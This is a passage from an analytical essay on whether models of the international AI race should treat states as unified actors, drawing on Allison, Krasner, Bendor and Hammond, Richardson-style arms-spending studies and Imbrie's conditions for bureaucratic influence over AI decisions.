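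In the same collection, Karl Mueller in effect replies that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail would feel intense pressure from outside. But that pressure would reach it through intelligence reports and briefings, so the agencies that write them would still matter.

### A benchmark for domestic causes

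Fearon's 1998 article on domestic politics supports a more modest defense, which uses the single actor only as a benchmark for judging how much domestic politics has worsened a policy. In the example with three offices, the state-level optimum was 0.75, but the country ended up at 0.3 if any office could deploy alone. The difference of 0.45 measures the harm done by the decision rule, and calculating it requires the state-level optimum.

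Fearon's broader definition of a domestic explanation also covers cases where differences in states' institutions, cultures or leaders' goals explain why their policies differ. Two perfectly unified states with enmities of 0.4 and 0.8 would qualify, even though each does what is best by its own standards. Someone could therefore believe that domestic politics shapes the AI race and still use single-actor models throughout.

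This benchmark does not forecast what the country will do, however, and using it requires an independent estimate of what the country stands to gain and lose. Without that estimate, as Allison warned, a modeler can make almost any policy look rational.

### Changing one number

Modelers can account for much of the evidence about biased leaders while still treating the state as one actor. Under the personal-enmity formula, a leader's private stakes change only the value of enmity, *e*, in the race model. Some divided governments can also be modeled as one actor. When a majority of three offices decides, the country behaves like a single player with the middle office's preferences.

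This works for forecasting as long as conditions don't change. Take two laggards, each 0.3 behind the frontrunner:

- The first has a leader who shares the nation's stakes, which are 100 for winning, 20 for losing and 0 for a disaster.
- The second nation's payoffs are 100, 60 and 0, but its leader has shelter and would keep 50 in a disaster.

Both leaders have an enmity of 0.8, so the frontrunner's safety level is 0.375 against either of them.

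Suppose new research convinces everyone that a disaster would be much worse, at −100 for either nation. The first leader's enmity falls to 80/200 = 0.4, and the frontrunner can double its safety level to 0.75. The second leader still has the shelter, so nothing changes in that race. A modeler who had estimated *e* from past behavior would have predicted both races correctly before the research came out, but would be wrong about the first race afterward. This error matters because race models exist largely to predict the effects of such changes.

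Some governments have no consistent preferences for a single number to represent. Suppose three offices have to decide what to do with a new AI system:

| Office | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air force | Deploy now | Test for another year | Cancel |
| Testing office | Test for another year | Cancel | Deploy now |
| Budget office | Cancel | Deploy now | Test for another year |

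One majority of the offices prefers deploying to testing, another prefers testing to canceling, and a third prefers canceling to deploying. The result therefore depends on the order in which the offices compare the options. If they first choose between deploying and testing, and then compare the winner with canceling, they cancel the system. If they start with testing against canceling, they deploy it. No value of *e* can reproduce this, because a single rational player can't have circular preferences.

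### Presidents choose their officials

Other defenders of the single-actor assumption dispute the evidence that governments are divided. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that Allison and others had badly underrated presidents' power. A president picks the people who run the agencies, decides whose advice to hear, and can dismiss anyone who disagrees too much. Kennedy relied heavily on his brother Robert during the missile crisis, though Robert's post didn't entitle him to a role in it. When a missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, Kennedy overrode his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft site.

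Krasner also pointed out that officials often don't take the positions their jobs would predict. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, at first called for a diplomatic response to the missiles in Cuba. In the 1966 and 1967 debates over Vietnam, he favored diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military.

Some of Allison's evidence looks weaker on a second reading. Ten days passed between the decision to send a U-2 over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles, and Allison blamed a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over who would fly it. Krasner attributed only five of those days to the quarrel. An engine failure and bad weather caused the rest of the delay.

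Krasner also had a moral objection. If the bureaucracy makes policy, voters have no reason to punish a president for it, and leaders may prefer to look "ineffectual rather than evil". Leaders could use the same excuse after an AI accident. For example, one political appointee signed the order that led to cuts at the Pentagon's testing office, and blaming the military's routines for any resulting accident would excuse him.

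The strongest objections to Krasner's argument are in his own article. He accepted that agencies can make policy when the president isn't paying attention, and that Allison was more convincing about how governments carry out decisions than about how they make them. Although Kennedy gave the blockade of Cuba almost all his time, the Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to surface before he and his advisers knew that it had made contact with Soviet vessels. Krasner concluded that the risks were even greater than the president knew.

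This is a large concession for a race model, because the safety level in the model is the care a country actually takes, and much of that depends on how people carry out decisions. Suppose an AI program involves 50 decisions a year that could each lead to a disaster. If the president made all of them, with a 0.2 percent risk each, the yearly risk would be about 10 percent. If the president can attend to only 10, and officials make the other 40 with a 1 percent risk each, the yearly risk is about 34 percent, even though the president could overrule any of those officials.

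### Loosely built alternatives

In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) object more to how Allison modeled divided government than to the idea itself. They sort models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether the many share goals, whether they are perfectly rational, and how much they know. Allison's organizational model and his model of bargaining officials can both fall into the same category, so it is hard to tell which assumption explains which result.

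Allison's single-actor model was also too weak a comparison. It assumed complete information, although uncertainty about a rival's strength and motives is central to international politics. A government that misjudges its rival may look divided or irrational when it is only badly informed. A fair test would compare a divided government with a single actor that has incomplete information, as in some of the later race models.

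Bendor and Hammond also ask why presidents would bargain with people they can fire. They answer that officials may have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, or may know more than the president does. Neither advantage gives officials unlimited power, because a president can seek other sources of information and is freer to choose when advisers are divided. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Kohl, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and top aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it.

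Officials who want the same thing can still argue bitterly about how to get it, so disagreement among them doesn't prove that their interests differ. Officials with the same interests are likely to try persuasion before bargaining, and better evidence could settle the matter. For example, two officials who both want to avoid an AI disaster might disagree about releasing a model only because one trusts its safety tests and the other doesn't.

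Several agencies doing the same work can also be a sign of good planning, though an observer could easily mistake it for rivalry. The US Navy had several teams work separately on a key component of its Polaris missile so that at least one would finish on time. If each of four teams has an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 percent (1 − 0.5⁴).

These criticisms seriously weaken the older bureaucratic theories, but they can mostly be answered with better models of what happens inside a state, which much of the later work provides. Davis specifies what the leader and the intelligence agency each want and know, and McMahon and Slantchev do the same for a ruler and a general. In both cases, the divided state behaves differently from a unitary one for reasons that anyone can check.

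Bendor and Hammond's complaint that Allison left out hierarchy also supports treating the state as more than one actor. They argue that an organization's structure determines who compares which options, so different structures can produce different policies, as in the example of the three offices. Drezner predicts in *Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy* that an agency created to promote an idea is more likely to survive if it is insulated from other agencies, but is then unlikely to influence the broad direction of policy. An independent AI safety office might therefore last for years without making anyone much more careful.

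### What arms spending responds to

If states act as single players watching their rivals, a country's military spending should respond to what its rival spends, but if organizations run on routine, it should depend mostly on what the country spent the year before.

The standard model of the first kind comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the arms race before the First World War. In its simplest form, the change in a country's arms spending each year is

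*k* × (rival's spending) − *a* × (own spending) + *g*.

Here *k* is how strongly the country reacts to its rival, *a* is the restraining effect of cost, and *g* covers standing grievances. Suppose two identical countries have *k* = 0.2, *a* = 0.3 and *g* = 10. Each country's spending settles at 100. If *k* rises to 0.25, spending settles at 200, and if *k* reaches 0.3, spending grows without limit.

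An organizational model leaves out the rival state. If the armed forces always ask for 10 percent more than last year's budget and the legislature always grants 95 percent of the request, the budget grows by 4.5 percent a year, whatever the rival does.

Ostrom (1977), in *Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models*, compared two models of US defense spending from 1954 to 1973, one based on Soviet spending and the other on a theory of how American agencies budget. Their forecasts were indistinguishable from each other and from those of a naive model, a simple rule that forecasters use as a minimum standard.

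In *Armaments, Detente, and Bureaucracy*, Rattinger (1975) studied the European members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact from 1950 on and found that bureaucratic momentum explained their spending much better than the other alliance's spending or the level of international tension. In a later German article, *Rüstung in Europa*, Rattinger again stressed how strong the trends were and how little tension mattered.

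However, the method favored momentum as an explanation. Rattinger first calculated how much spending would normally grow, then counted only departures from that path as possible reactions to the other side. If two alliances each raised spending by 5 percent a year because they expected the other to, the method would attribute the entire increase to momentum. Many of these countries also relied on a superpower for protection, so they had less reason to match the other side than the United States or the Soviet Union did.

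Rattinger (1976) acknowledged in *Econometrics and Arms Races* that this kind of evidence is weak, because researchers often had to apply "almost ridiculously oversimplified models to short series of unreliable data". With six observations and four explanatory variables, a model has to explain more than 99 percent of the variation for the result to be statistically significant. His own study of the Middle East, *From War to War to War*, treated 1967 to 1973 as a separate arms race, which leaves about seven observations if the data are yearly.

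The standard statistical method can make the case for momentum look stronger than it is. Suppose half of each year's spending carries over to the next, and so does half of any unexplained shock, such as a war. By a formula in the 1976 article, the method would then estimate the carryover of spending at (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.8 instead of 0.5, even with many years of data. Budgets would look much more like the product of routine than they really were. Very short series can produce the opposite error, so we can't correct old results just by lowering them.

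The data on rivals were poor too. In *Defense budget interactions revisited*, Shishko (1977) re-estimated a model of American, Soviet and Chinese budgets after the CIA revised its figures for Soviet spending. He used two statistical techniques, and neither produced estimates that could help the United States choose a strategy. American leaders could only have reacted to the figures they had at the time, so even a perfect later figure for Soviet spending might be the wrong one to use in the model.

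Evidence that domestic politics affects military spending doesn't necessarily count against treating the state as one actor. *Military Spending in the United States, Soviet Union, and the People's Republic* (Cusack and Ward 1981) compares a modified Richardson model with the idea that leaders use military budgets partly to deal with domestic political problems. A president who raised spending to win an election would fit that idea but would still be a single decision-maker. Such evidence would challenge the claim that leaders share the nation's stakes, but not the claim that one actor decides. Evidence of momentum in spending doesn't rule out a single actor either, since a unified government might plan its budgets years ahead.

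These studies therefore give us reason not to assume that rivals simply react to each other, but they give little support to bureaucratic theories. They also measure spending, whereas AI race models predict how much care a country takes. Two countries could match each other's AI budgets exactly while one tested its systems thoroughly and the other hardly tested them.

### Sorting decisions about AI

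The single-actor model is likely to work best when bureaucratic politics matters least. In the 2019 War on the Rocks article, Andrew Imbrie, a former State Department official, gave four conditions under which it should matter less. It should matter less in crises than in calm periods, and less when leaders are setting the agenda or choosing among options than when officials are drafting or carrying out a policy. It should also matter less when political appointees decide than when career staff do, and less in decisions about the use of force than in decisions about budgets.

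The table applies these conditions to three kinds of AI decision. "Leader" means the condition favors a single-actor model, and "agencies" means it doesn't.

| Condition | Long buildup | Sudden breakthrough | Wartime deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis or calm | Agencies | Leader | Leader |
| Stage of policy | Agencies | Leader at first, then agencies | Leader for the order, agencies for its execution |
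| Career staff or appointees | Agencies, unless appointees step in | Leader | Mixed |
| Force or budgets | Agencies | Depends on the response | Leader |

A long buildup is the worst case for the single-actor model, since all four conditions usually favor modeling the agencies separately. *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (McBride, 2025) argues that discussions of the AI race often focus on computing power, energy, talent and capital and neglect bureaucracy. A modeler could count the quality of a country's bureaucracy as part of the country's capability, but that wouldn't show how careful its agencies were.

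The single-actor model looks most suitable for a sudden breakthrough, because the president would probably take charge. But Krasner adds that a president with little time may have to accept whatever options the agencies have ready. The Air Force, for example, had doubts about a limited strike on Cuba because it had classified the missiles there as mobile. Civilian experts found that they were not, but only in the week after Kennedy chose the blockade, which he might well have chosen anyway. If nobody had prepared a way to run an AI system under tight limits, a president in a crisis might likewise have to choose between deploying it and shutting it down. The model could then predict the choice well, but only if the modeler knew which options the agencies had prepared during the buildup.

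In wartime, the head of government usually decides whether to use force, but may never be involved in much of the military's use of AI. *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war*, an essay on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, argues that the important issue is how bureaucracies use AI in war, not whether AI will run an army of robots. If so, the risk could come from thousands of routine uses in targeting and surveillance that no president sees. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) asked experts to consider how AI would affect top-level government decisions during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and the effects they examined included bureaucratic politics.

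### Leaders who take up AI themselves

Imbrie expected agencies to have a large say over AI because there was no immediate crisis, governments had already set their broad goals, and few leaders understood the technology. The Pentagon then planned to spend less than $1 billion on AI in its 2020 budget. By 2026 President Trump was personally deciding whether agencies could use a particular company's models, and political appointees were negotiating contract terms. The condition about career staff and appointees has therefore changed the most, at least in the United States, and the change favors a single-actor model.

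The uneven response to Trump's order on Anthropic and the uncertain funding of the autonomous warfare command suggest that the conditions about budgets and the stage of policy still favor the agencies.

It is less clear whether the AI race now counts as a crisis. Leaders increasingly treat it as urgent, but Imbrie's argument also relies on the public rallying behind the president. Most Americans said in October 2026 that AI was developing too fast, so a president who wanted to speed it up could not count on that support.

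China shows that a leader's personal involvement doesn't remove the problem. By 2019 Xi Jinping had created a high-level commission to push military and civilian organizations to share technology. But Imbrie described Chinese agencies that guarded their data and hid damaging information about lower officials from their superiors. Even though Xi could order these agencies to cooperate, he relied on them to report whether they had.

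A leader can also pay attention to AI without understanding it. Bendor and Hammond argue that officials have the most influence over a president who doesn't realize what he doesn't know. A head of government who is very confident about AI but knows little about it could make every important decision alone and still base those decisions on advisers' account of the situation.

When a leader takes control, the assumption that one actor decides becomes more accurate, but it also matters more whether that actor's stakes match the nation's. A president's hopes for a place in history hardly affect AI policy if career officials make it, but could affect it a great deal if the president decides alone.
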